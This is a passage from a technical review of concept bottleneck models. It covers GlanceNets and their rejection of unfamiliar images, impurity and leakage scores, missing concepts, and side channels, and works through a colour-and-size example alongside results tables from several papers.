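where z contains all the coordinates and z_c only the named ones. The terms reward an accurate picture and a correct answer. R is the same penalty for departing from the concept labels that Locatello and colleagues added to the beta-VAE. The main change is in the reference distribution p(z | y), which has a separate Gaussian for each class instead of one for all images. The centre of each Gaussian serves as its class's prototype, a typical position for the images of that class.

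Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottlenecks on dSprites, CelebA and MPI3D, which shows objects held by a robot arm. They supplied concept labels for 1 to 100 percent of the training images, which gave 15 comparisons. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of them and similar task accuracy in 14. The advantage in alignment reached 15 percent on dSprites and was at least 8 percent on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8 percent when all the images had labels, and it disappeared when only 10 percent did. With 1 percent labelled, neither model learned the CelebA concepts well.

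The CelebA test was easier than it sounds because it used only the ten attributes ordinary bottlenecks could already predict well. The researchers also constructed the classes themselves, for example by grouping similar images, so nobody needed to solve these tasks. They measured alignment with a linear version of DCI, which tests for mixing between concepts but only indirectly for a simple, monotone relation.

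#### Refusing unfamiliar images

Even a well-aligned coordinate may lose its meaning on images unlike those in training. GlanceNets therefore check each new image before classifying it. An image passes if its representation lies close enough to some class's prototype and the decoder can reconstruct the image accurately enough. Marconato and colleagues set both limits to include 95 percent of the training images.

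In one test, the models learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from handwritten 4s and 5s. The researchers then used the coordinates for these two concepts to classify all the other digits as odd or even. Neither concept applies to any of these digits, so a model whose coordinates carried no other information could only guess. The test score is 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. When a GlanceNet rejected an image, the researchers assigned it a random answer.

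In another test, the models learned shape, size and rotation from dSprites images with the shape near the centre. The researchers then moved the shapes towards the corners and classified them by position, which no coordinate was supposed to encode.

| Model | Digits: score | Digits: accuracy implied | Position: score | Position: accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28% | 64% | 80% | 90% |
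| GlanceNet without the check | about 30% | about 65% | 98% | 99% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | about 51% | negligible | about 50% |

Without the check, the GlanceNets did no better than the ordinary bottlenecks. The protection came from rejecting images, about 85 percent of them in the digit test, and not from coordinates keeping their meaning. The scoring also favours rejection, since a model that rejected every image would score a perfect 0. In practice, the check provides a warning. If a small red object looked unfamiliar enough, the model would reject it instead of labelling it blue, but somebody would still have to deal with the rejected image.

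### Impurity scores

To measure how far coordinates stray from their concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues look at what else each coordinate can predict. They train a small network to predict concept j from coordinate i alone and record its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They then repeat the procedure with the true value of concept i in place of the coordinate. The oracle impurity score (OIS) compares the two sets of results:

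OIS = (2/k) · √(Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)²),

where k is the number of concepts, A holds the AUCs for the coordinates and T those for the true values. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

#### A worked score

Take the leaky r from the colour and size example, with all four kinds of object equally common.

1. True colour says nothing about size, so it predicts size with an AUC of 0.5.
2. The leaky r reveals the size of red objects. The best predictor gives large red objects the score 1, small red objects 0, and all blue objects 0.5.
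3. Pick a random large object and a random small one. With probability ½ the large object is red and wins outright. With probability ½ it is blue. It then wins against a small red object and ties with a small blue one, which counts as ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.
4. The AUC is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.875.

| Source of the prediction | Predicting colour | Predicting size |
|---|---|---|
| True colour | 1 | 0.5 |
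| Leaky r | 1 | 0.875 |
| True size | 0.5 | 1 |
| s | 0.5 | 1 |

Only one entry differs from its true counterpart, by 0.375, so the score is (2/2) × 0.375 = 0.375, despite perfect concept accuracy.

If r instead measured only size, it would predict colour with an AUC of 0.5 and size with an AUC of 1, whereas true colour gives 1 and 0.5. The score would be √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. This result requires test images with all four combinations of colour and size. If every red object is large and every blue one small, colour and size predict each other perfectly and all the entries are 1, so the size detector gets a perfect score of 0 and the measure fails to detect the substitution.

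#### What the scores found

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the measure on two artificial representations of five concepts. In the pure one, each coordinate was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure one, they divided each range into 16 bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts. All five concepts could then be identified from any single coordinate, although rounding the coordinate to 0 or 1 still correctly showed whether its own concept was present.

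The average OIS rose from 0.05 for the pure representation to 0.23 for the impure one. MIG was 0.9993 for both, and DCI fell only from 0.9999 to 0.995. OIS is more sensitive here, but it still understates the problem. In this data, the true value of one concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. If the small network had decoded the bands perfectly, each of the 20 entries for other concepts would have been 0.42 too high, and the score would have been 2 × 0.42 × √20 / 5, or about 0.75. A low score may therefore mean only that the network used for the test failed to find the extra information.

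The scores also help explain why some interventions go wrong. On dSprites, the researchers trained one bottleneck whose coordinates were probabilities between 0 and 1 and another whose coordinates were unbounded values. The two had fairly similar concept and task accuracy, but the unbounded version was much less pure. As the researchers replaced more of the predicted concepts with the true ones, task accuracy rose for the model with probabilities and fell for the unbounded one. If a coordinate also carries information about a second concept, overwriting it changes the information the downstream model receives about both.

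Using concept labels did not guarantee pure coordinates. Bottlenecks had the purest individual coordinates of all the methods tested, but those of concept whitening, which also uses labels, were at least as impure as those of methods without labels. Coordinates were also less pure in networks with too few units, especially when the encoder was the part that was too small.

The OIS examines one coordinate at a time, so it misses information that exists only in combinations of coordinates. The paper therefore adds a niche impurity score, which removes the coordinates that correlate with a concept and tests whether the remaining ones, taken together, can still predict it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found this kind of duplication in BERT, a language model trained without concept labels. Two methods each located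 a part of BERT's representation from which a classifier could read a person's gender as well as from the whole. With one of the methods, however, a classifier could still read gender from the rest of the representation, so finding a part that carries a concept does not show that it is the only one.

### Concepts that go together in the world

Many concepts are correlated for good reasons. The labels of the bird photographs are highly correlated with one another, and in photographs of faces, baldness may be correlated with beards. Statistical independence is the wrong target for such concepts, because a representation can achieve it only by distorting them.

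Suppose again that 80 percent of red objects are large and 80 percent of blue ones are small. A faithful colour coordinate predicts size with an AUC of 0.8, as true colour does, so its OIS is 0. Concept whitening, which removes the correlation, gave a "red" coordinate of about 1.19C − 0.40T. Its four values are all different, so it determines size completely, with an AUC of 1 rather than 0.8. The "large" coordinate determines colour in the same way. The OIS is therefore √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

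Marconato and colleagues replace independence with a causal condition. Two properties may be correlated because of a common cause, such as how the photographs were chosen, even though changing one has no effect on the other. Alignment then requires only that the colour coordinate stay the same when size changes and colour does not. To test this, one fixes the colour, forces the other factors to new values, and compares the coordinate's distribution before and after. The distribution should not change, whatever the new values are. A coordinate that encodes only colour passes this test even if colour and size are strongly correlated in the data, while one that detects size fails because it changes when a red object is made smaller.

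Testing whether a coordinate meets the causal definition is easy when a program draws the images. For photographs, researchers would have to find or create pictures that differ in only one property, and some combinations of properties may be rare or impossible.

#### When one concept causes another

Some properties vary together because one causes the other. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal's temperature and colour. Heating the metal changes its colour, so it should move both the temperature coordinate and the colour coordinate. But temperature should affect the colour coordinate only by changing the metal's actual colour, so if the colour is held fixed, changing the temperature should not move the colour coordinate. Changing the colour alone, for example with paint, should not move the temperature coordinate.

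For concepts that are hard to separate, the definition can apply to groups. Two coordinates might encode an object's position on a surface as its distance and angle from a corner, while a person thinks in terms of left-right and up-down. Each coordinate mixes the person's two concepts, but the pair encodes only position. Marconato and colleagues accept such mixing if the person can anticipate how the group will change. Nose shape and sky colour would make a poor group, because nobody would expect one to change with the other. Whether people can follow a particular mixture is a psychological question that the paper leaves to user studies.

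Alignment guarantees that changes in the world appear correctly in the representation, but not that a change to the representation has the consequences it would have in the world. In a standard concept bottleneck, no concept coordinate depends on another. If a person corrects the temperature of a piece of metal from cold to white-hot, the colour coordinate stays at grey, and the downstream model receives a description of grey, white-hot metal, which could not exist.

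To rule this out, the model would need causal links that match the person's. Marconato and colleagues express this requirement, known as causal abstraction, by saying that two procedures should produce the same coordinates. One changes the temperature in the person's causal model, works out the new colour, and translates both into coordinates. The other translates the temperature change first, then uses the model's own links to work out the colour. A bottleneck without links between its concepts fails this test even if every coordinate is perfectly aligned, so a user who corrects one concept also has to correct everything it causes.

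## Information lost when the concepts are incomplete

The downstream model in a strict bottleneck can use only the properties that people chose to label, even if every coordinate means exactly what its label says. If the task depends on a property they did not label, the model lacks information it needs to make accurate predictions.

### What a missing concept costs

Let X be the image, C the true values of the labelled concepts and Y the task label. If the image determines the concepts, the information it holds about the task splits into two parts:

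I(Y; X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C).

The second part is what the image still reveals about the task once the concepts are known. A downstream model that sees only C computes its answer Ŷ from C, and the data processing inequality states that no computation can add information about Y, so

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C).

The model therefore forgoes at least I(Y; X | C) bits, however large it is and however long it trains.

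The earlier task of classifying objects as blue, small red or large red requires 1.5 bits. With colour as the only labelled concept, the model gets 1 of them and loses 0.5. When r is 0, the answer "blue" is always right. When r is 1, half of the objects are small and half are large, so either red answer is right half the time. The best possible accuracy is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75 percent, compared with 100 percent for a model that also receives the size.

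Accuracy does not rise in proportion to the bits of information a concept provides. If size were the only labelled concept, it would provide half a bit, but the best possible accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as always answering "blue". Knowing the size rules out one of the two red classes but leaves the other no more likely than blue.

The split assumes that the image determines the concepts. The majority-voted bird labels break this assumption, since they may describe parts that the photograph hides. The true concepts can then hold information that the image lacks, and the difference between the two sources becomes

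I(Y; X) − I(Y; C) = I(Y; X | C) − I(Y; C | X).

This is why correcting concepts can raise accuracy on the birds above anything a network achieves from the photographs alone.

### Completeness, accuracy and the number of concepts

A list of concepts C is complete for a task if I(Y; X | C) is 0, meaning that the input X gives no information about the label Y beyond what C already gives. Espinosa Zarlenga requires only that it be close to 0. Completeness depends on the task. For example, colour alone is complete for sorting red objects from blue ones, but useless for sorting large objects from small ones.

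Concept accuracy measures how often the encoder predicts the listed concepts correctly, which is separate from whether the list is complete. If the list contains only colour, an encoder that gets every colour right has perfect concept accuracy, but the list still lacks half a bit of information. A list of colour and size is complete even if the encoder gets a third of the sizes wrong.

The number of concepts is also a poor measure of how much information they carry. Adding "blue" and "warm-coloured" to "red" gives three concepts and no new information. A new concept contributes I(Y; C_new | C_old), the information about Y that it adds to the existing concepts. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) arrange concepts along the branches of a decision tree and report matching the accuracy of ordinary bottlenecks with substantially fewer concepts.

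A designer also cannot judge concepts one at a time. Suppose the task is to predict m, which is 1 for small blue and large red objects and 0 for the others. Neither colour nor size alone gives any information about m, but together they determine it completely, so a designer who tested each concept separately would discard both.

The loss is easy to calculate for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs with 100 equally common classes in 20 groups of five, such as five kinds of flower. If the group is the only concept, it supplies log₂ 20 = 4.32 of the log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits needed to identify the class. The missing 2.32 bits are a choice among five classes, so accuracy cannot exceed 20 percent. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained such a bottleneck in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. It reached 20 percent accuracy when they supplied the true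 groups and 11 percent when it predicted them.

### Removing concepts from birds and animals

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cuts the list of concepts from 112 to 22 for the CUB birds and from 85 to 9 for AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Its strict bottleneck passes on only yes-or-no values, so it can't carry extra information in intermediate scores.

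| | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Task accuracy, strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Task accuracy, ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Concept AUC, strict bottleneck | 97.8% | 97.0% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The bottleneck's task accuracy fell by 22 to 24 points, while its concept predictions stayed almost as accurate as before. A designer who checked only concept accuracy would have missed the drop in task accuracy.

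On the animals, even the nine true concepts allow only 76 percent accuracy, so the missing concepts explain most of the fall. On the birds, with one set of labels per species, 84.9 percent is about what one would expect if the 22 concepts gave the 200 species 170 different descriptions. If the shortfall came from 30 pairs of species with identical descriptions, the true concepts would lack only about 0.3 of the 7.6 bits needed to name a species. Errors in the predicted concepts probably account for much of the remaining loss. With 112 overlapping attributes, a model that gets one wing colour wrong still has plenty of other evidence, but with 22 the same error may lead it to name the wrong species. The ordinary network, which uses no concepts, also did 4 points worse in the 22-concept experiment, so some of the bottleneck's fall may come from other differences in the set-up.

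A missing concept can also make the labelled ones confusing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from each pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A traveller who goes underground gets closer to both poles, which the person cannot explain without adding depth to the list. The researchers look for such contradictions by comparing labelled concepts with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an unconstrained model. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, their measure distinguished the two only when it weighted directions by their effect on the task. The measure might help designers detect that a list of concepts is incomplete, but it does not identify the missing concept.

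### Adding concepts

The direct remedy is to label the missing concepts. In the colour example, size labels recover all of the lost half bit. But labels are expensive, and rare concepts may be too hard to learn. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that people often cannot tell in advance which concepts a future task will need.

Language models can propose concepts much more cheaply than people can, and vision-language models can label them. But in the evaluations that Espinosa Zarlenga reviews, models built on these concepts still tend to be less accurate than unconstrained networks, which suggests that the generated lists are incomplete too. The method also requires that the concepts can be put into words and that a model can recognize them, and neither may be true in specialized fields.

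#### Splitting a concept into finer ones

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, look for the missing detail inside concepts that already have labels. They start from a concept embedding model, which gives each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. The vectors vary from image to image, so the vector for "contains vegetables" may differ between pictures of onions and pictures of carrots. Their method, Concept Splitting, has four steps:

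1. Collect a concept's vectors from the training images, separating those where the model predicts the concept from those where it does not.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group to find recurring features.
3. Treat each feature as a new sub-concept, and label an image as having it if the image activates the feature.
4. Train a new model on the original concepts and the new ones. People can name a sub-concept by looking at the images that activate it most.

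In the colour example, the vector for "red" might contain separate features for small and large objects. Splitting the vector into those features would recover the half bit without any size labels. This works only if the first model already stored size in that vector, and the features may not match properties people would name. Hill and colleagues report that a user study and other tests gave evidence that the sub-concepts were interpretable. They also report that the new models had competitive task accuracy and responded to corrections at both levels.

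The hierarchy also brings an assumption of its own. The new model estimates a parent concept's probability as

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that imply the parent and p⁻ the highest among those that exclude it. If "onions" scores 0.9 and the best excluding sub-concept 0.1, "vegetables" gets 0.9. But a picture containing only peas, for which no sub-concept exists, might score 0 on both sides and leave "vegetables" at 0.5.

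### Side channels and idle concepts

A side channel removes the need to find names for the missing concepts, because its unlabelled coordinates R can carry whatever information the concept list lacks. Without a side channel, that information may leak into the concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies incomplete concept lists as one of the main causes of leakage.

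The difficulty is that the task loss rewards a side channel for any useful information, including information the concepts already carry. Suppose again that colour is the only labelled concept. Two different side channels both allow perfect accuracy:

| The side channel carries | Bits about the class beyond colour | Bits shared with colour | What the downstream model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 | 0 | Colour and the side channel |
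| The class itself | 0.5 | 1 | The side channel alone |

With the second, the downstream model can give r a weight of 0. Concept accuracy remains perfect because the concept loss still applies, but correcting r has no effect on the answer.

Marcou and colleagues found that, on a bird dataset with 22 concepts, correcting concepts still improved task accuracy when the model had 20 unlabelled coordinates. In a model with 500 unlabelled coordinates and no training to keep the concepts in use, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts the researchers corrected. The two models' concept predictions were similar.

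#### Measuring reliance on the side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures reliance on the side channel by replacing its value with one that does not depend on the image. The share of predictions that stay the same is the sidechannel independence score. In the example, a model whose side channel encodes size keeps all its "blue" answers and half of its "red" ones, so it scores 75 percent. A model that gets the class from the side channel gives one fixed answer after the replacement and scores at most 50 percent.

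A perfectly accurate model could score at most 75 percent here, because colour alone gives the right answer at most 75 percent of the time. A low score may therefore reflect concepts missing from the list as well as needless duplication.

Debot and Marra also found that models relied on side channels needlessly. In one task, models added two handwritten digits, with the digits as the concepts. Although this list of concepts is complete, models trained only for accuracy still used their side channels heavily. A linear downstream model can also rely on a side channel because no linear rule can compute m from colour and size, even though the two determine it. If the side channel carries "large and red" and "small and blue", a linear model can compute m by adding them. Simplifying the last step to make it readable can therefore increase the model's dependence on inputs that nobody can interpret.

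As a remedy, the paper adds a training penalty for disagreement between predictions made with and without the side channel. On CelebA, the accuracy of a linear model that predicts whether a face is young fell from 84.9 to 84.8 percent, while the model's largest weights moved from unnamed coordinates to concepts such as grey hair. On the digit task, however, the linear models became independent of the side channel only by becoming very inaccurate.

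### Separating the side channel from the concepts

Another approach lets the side channel contribute any amount of information, provided it doesn't repeat the concepts. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the mutual information between the concepts and the side channel, I(C; R). In the example, this mutual information is 0 bits for the side channel that carries size and 1 bit for the one that carries the class, so training now favors the first.

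In practice, the coordinates are continuous and numerous, so the penalty has to be estimated. In the 2023 preprint, Zabounidis and colleagues train a second network to predict the side channel from an image's concepts. They compare the log-probability this network assigns to the same image's side channel with the log-probability it assigns to a different image's. If the concepts carry no information about the side channel, the two are equal on average, and the main model is trained to shrink the difference between them. During training, the downstream model receives the true concepts, as in an independent bottleneck, and the task loss reaches the encoder only through the side channel.

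To see what each model used, the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of a random other image, and finally scrambled the side channel. The preprint gives these task accuracies:

| Data and model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, bottleneck | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary side channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
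| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB, bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| CUB, ordinary side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| CUB, with penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee X-rays (OAI), bottleneck | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Knee X-rays, ordinary side channel | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Knee X-rays, with penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

With an ordinary side channel, giving the CIFAR-100 model the concepts of the wrong image lowered its accuracy by only one point, so the concepts had little effect on its predictions. With the penalty, the same substitution cut accuracy from 60 to 8 percent, and giving the model the true concepts helped more than it did without the penalty.

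Supplying true concepts is a weaker test than supplying wrong ones. A rival method whitens the concepts and side channel together, which removes only linear correlation. It also reached 96 percent on the birds with true concepts, but it still reached 60 percent with random ones, compared with 19 percent for the mutual-information penalty, so its side channel must still have contained much of the concept information.

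The 2026 paper extends the comparison to CelebA and a set of animal photographs (AA2). Across all five collections, Zabounidis and colleagues report that ordinary side channels overlap considerably with the concepts, and that the penalty restores the model's reliance on its concepts and its response to interventions without reducing predictive performance. The preprint's figures are less favourable on two of the three collections in the table. Penalized models scored 3 points lower on the birds and 5 points lower on the X-rays than models with an ordinary side channel. But the concept lists for those two collections are nearly complete, so the side channel had little to add, and the penalized models stayed within 2 points of the strict bottlenecks.

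The penalty is harder to justify when the concepts are poor. When the researchers used the raw bird annotations without a majority vote, supplying the "true" concepts lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 47 to 37 percent. The model with an ordinary side channel made little use of the concepts and reached 76 percent, which the penalty reduced to 73 percent.

#### When the missing concept is correlated with the labelled ones

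Requiring the side channel to be independent of the known concepts also causes a problem when concepts are correlated. If 80 percent of red objects are large and 80 percent of blue ones are small, colour and size share 0.28 bits, so a side channel that carries exactly the missing concept, size, is penalised. The variable m, which is 1 when an object has the usual size for its colour, is not penalised, because 80 percent of both red and blue objects have m = 1. Colour and m together supply everything the task needs, but a side channel that carries m does not represent size on its own.

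Marcou and colleagues allow the dependence and try to make use of it. Their model treats the concept scores and side channel as jointly Gaussian and estimates their covariances for each image. When a person corrects a concept, the model shifts the side channel to match. For one concept and one unlabelled coordinate, the shift is

(covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected score − predicted score).

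If the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 1 and a concept is corrected from −1 to 2, the unlabelled coordinate moves by 1.5. Another loss term penalizes answers that are wrong after every concept is set to its true value.

This model reached 68.2 percent accuracy on the 22-concept birds and 91.8 percent on the 9-concept animals, compared with 47.9 and 68.2 percent for the strict bottleneck. When the researchers corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy passed 90 percent, more than the 84.9 percent a linear classifier achieved from those concepts alone. With the added loss, the model still responded to corrections even with 500 unlabelled coordinates. However, the side channel remains unnamed, and corrections cause only a small shift when the model estimates little covariance within an image.

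### Information worth discarding

I(Y; X | C) includes any information in the image that helps predict the label in a particular dataset, whether or not the task depends on it. Suppose colour is the only concept and 90 percent of large red objects appear on grass, while 90 percent of small red ones appear on sand. A side channel that carries only the background raises accuracy from 75 to 95 percent. On new photographs where background is unrelated to size, accuracy returns to 75 percent, and if the pattern reverses, it falls to 55. Under this formula, the background counts as information lost in a strict bottleneck, even though a designer would want to exclude it.

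Side channels and their penalties do not distinguish useful cues from accidental ones. Background is independent of colour in the example, so the mutual-information penalty would not keep it out of the side channel. Telling the two kinds of cue apart requires outside knowledge, or photographs in which the accidental pattern does not hold.

Some predictive information is unwelcome, such as a person's sex in a model that ranks job applicants. Leaving a protected attribute A off the concept list does not guarantee its removal, because other concepts, such as having a beard, may reveal it. If a strict bottleneck passes on only the true concept values C, the data processing inequality limits the information that the prediction Ŷ carries about A: I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; C). This limit is 0 only if the concepts together carry no information about A, and it no longer holds if a side channel passes other information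 to the predictor.

People can at least object to the concepts they can see in a readable list. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a method in which users mark the concepts a model should not rely on. The method converts those judgements into extra labels for individual training images, then retrains the model with techniques for reducing bias. It outperformed earlier retraining methods on datasets with known accidental correlations, with feedback from both real and automated experts.

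## Extra information hidden in concept scores

A strict bottleneck with no label for size should be unable to distinguish small red objects from large red ones. Many trained bottlenecks can, because a concept score can take any value between 0 and 1 and so can encode more than whether the concept is present. When the downstream model relies on this extra information, called leakage, it no longer uses the concepts as a reader would expect.

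### A colour score that also encodes size

Suppose colour is the only labelled concept. The encoder gives every blue object a score of 0.1, every small red object 0.7 and every large red object 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, it gets every colour right. From this single number r, a linear downstream model can compute a score for each class and pick the highest:

- blue: 0
- small red: 10r − 4
- large red: 20r − 12

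| Value of r | Blue | Small red | Large red | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −3 | −10 | Blue |
| 0.7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Small red |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Large red |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 | Large red |

The model classifies every image correctly, although true colour alone allows only 75 percent accuracy. A reader would take a score of 0.7 to mean a lower probability that the object is red, but the downstream model uses it as evidence that the object is small.

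Now suppose a person looks at a small red object, agrees that it is red, and sets r to 1. The predicted colour was already right, but the answer changes to large red. If the person confirms the colour of every image this way, accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. Setting r to its 95th percentile to mark red as present, as Koh and colleagues did for unbounded scores, does not help, because that percentile is 0.9 here. Only a value near 0.7 gives the right answer, and a person who thinks of r as colour has no reason to enter it.

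### Where the extra information comes from

Joint training encourages a score like this because it lowers the task loss. The same pattern can arise by accident. Small objects are harder to see, so an encoder trained only to recognise colour may give them less extreme scores. In sequential training, the downstream model is trained on those scores and can use the difference.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated several kinds of leakage in 2021. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they showed that continuous concept scores let a downstream model use information about other concepts or about the task. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* cites them as finding that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. But Margeloiu and colleagues found almost no gain from leakage in sequential models with one concept each, so the amount of leakage must depend on the data and the concepts.

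*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* also compares several causes, using synthetic data, bird photographs and images of skin lesions:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as the weight λ on the concept loss rose, but it levelled off above zero. At weights of about 10 or more, either task performance dropped or leakage rose again.
- **Scores with too much room.** Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.
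- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A last step that is too simple.** When the task was a non-linear function of the concepts, a linear downstream model led to more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The result for linear models is a problem for designers who choose a linear last step because people can read it. If the true rule is not linear, training may push the part that a linear step can't represent into the concept scores. People could still read the weights, but the scores would no longer measure only the concepts they are named after.

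### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ its predicted score and Y the task label. Task leakage means that the score carries more information about the task than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Inter-concept leakage means that the score carries too much information about another concept, j:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Here i and j must be different concepts. If they were the same, the right-hand side would be the entropy of Cᵢ, and no score can carry more information about Cᵢ than that.

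*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* turns these ideas into two scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of predicted scores with pairs of true concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Because ICL compares two predicted scores, it can also rise when both scores depend on the same irrelevant property, such as image brightness, even if neither contains information about the other's true concept.

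Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what all the scores together add once the true concepts are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

In the colour example, true colour provides 1 of the class's 1.5 bits and the leaky r provides all 1.5, so the CTL of r is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The measure used by Makonnen and colleagues gives 0.5 bits. The table adds two variations.

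| Situation | CTL of the colour score | ICL | I(Y; Ĉ \| C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only colour has labels, and r is 0.1, 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.33 | – | 0.5 bits |
| The same r, but size also has labels and an accurate score | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0 bits |
| Only colour has labels, r is 0 or 1, and half of the small red objects count as blue | 0 | – | 0.16 bits |

When size also has labels, the true concepts determine the class, so no score can add information about the class and the conditional measure is 0. But the downstream model may still infer size from r, so correcting the colour would also change the size it infers. The conditional measure therefore does not detect a leak that can spoil interventions.

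The last row helps explain why papers seem to disagree about whether yes-or-no concepts leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts, trained independently of the task, as free of leakage by construction. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues as finding that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. A yes-or-no score has no intermediate values, but its mistakes can still carry information. If the encoder calls a red object blue only when it is small, the mistake reveals the size to anyone who knows the true colour. The conditional measure counts this as leakage, but CTL is 0 because the mistakes destroy more information about the class than they reveal.

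#### Estimating the amounts

For real networks, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the task label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. The difference between the classifiers' average log losses estimates the leakage. The researchers tested this method on synthetic data, controlling how much extra information entered the scores. The estimates followed the intended trend in nearly all settings. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable classifier.

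Some estimates came out negative, though the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to noise and limits of the implementation. The estimate is the difference in predictive performance between two separately trained classifiers, so it falls below zero whenever the classifier with more inputs predicts worse.

Leakage can fail to show up at all in standard accuracy figures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares two models trained on 3D Shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, that both predicted every concept and task label correctly. When true concepts replaced all the predicted ones, the model with more concept supervision was as accurate as a downstream model trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate.

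The researchers used this shortfall to check their scores. Across eight data sets, its correlation with CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and its correlation with the impurity score described earlier ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. But the shortfall is an imperfect standard. In the colour example, the leaky model's accuracy falls to 75 percent after full intervention, which is the best a model trained on true colour can do. The shortfall is therefore 0, even though a quarter of the answers depended on the leak.

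### Giving a model its own answers

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a synthetic benchmark of robot drawings. The task is to tell two types of robot apart, the concepts are body parts, and the researchers know the rule that links them. In one version, the concept list names only the six foot shapes that appear in training, although the test images contain ten. They measured leakage in four designs trained on this list:

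| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (an uncertain vector for each concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These values come from a single training run. The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that before any intervention it predicts the label directly from the image. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts.

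In another experiment, similar to the colour example, they intervened on each model by rounding its own concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding leaves every predicted concept the same, so a model that used only the yes-or-no values would give the same answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention.

| Source of the concepts and labels | Bottleneck: own answers / true values | Embedding model: own answers / true values |
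|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 0.0 / +25.4 | −16.4 / +18.0 |
| The list with six foot shapes, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 / −14.7 | −3.6 / −1.0 |
| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 / −7.8 | −5.1 / −3.7 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 / −5.2 | −5.3 / −4.1 |

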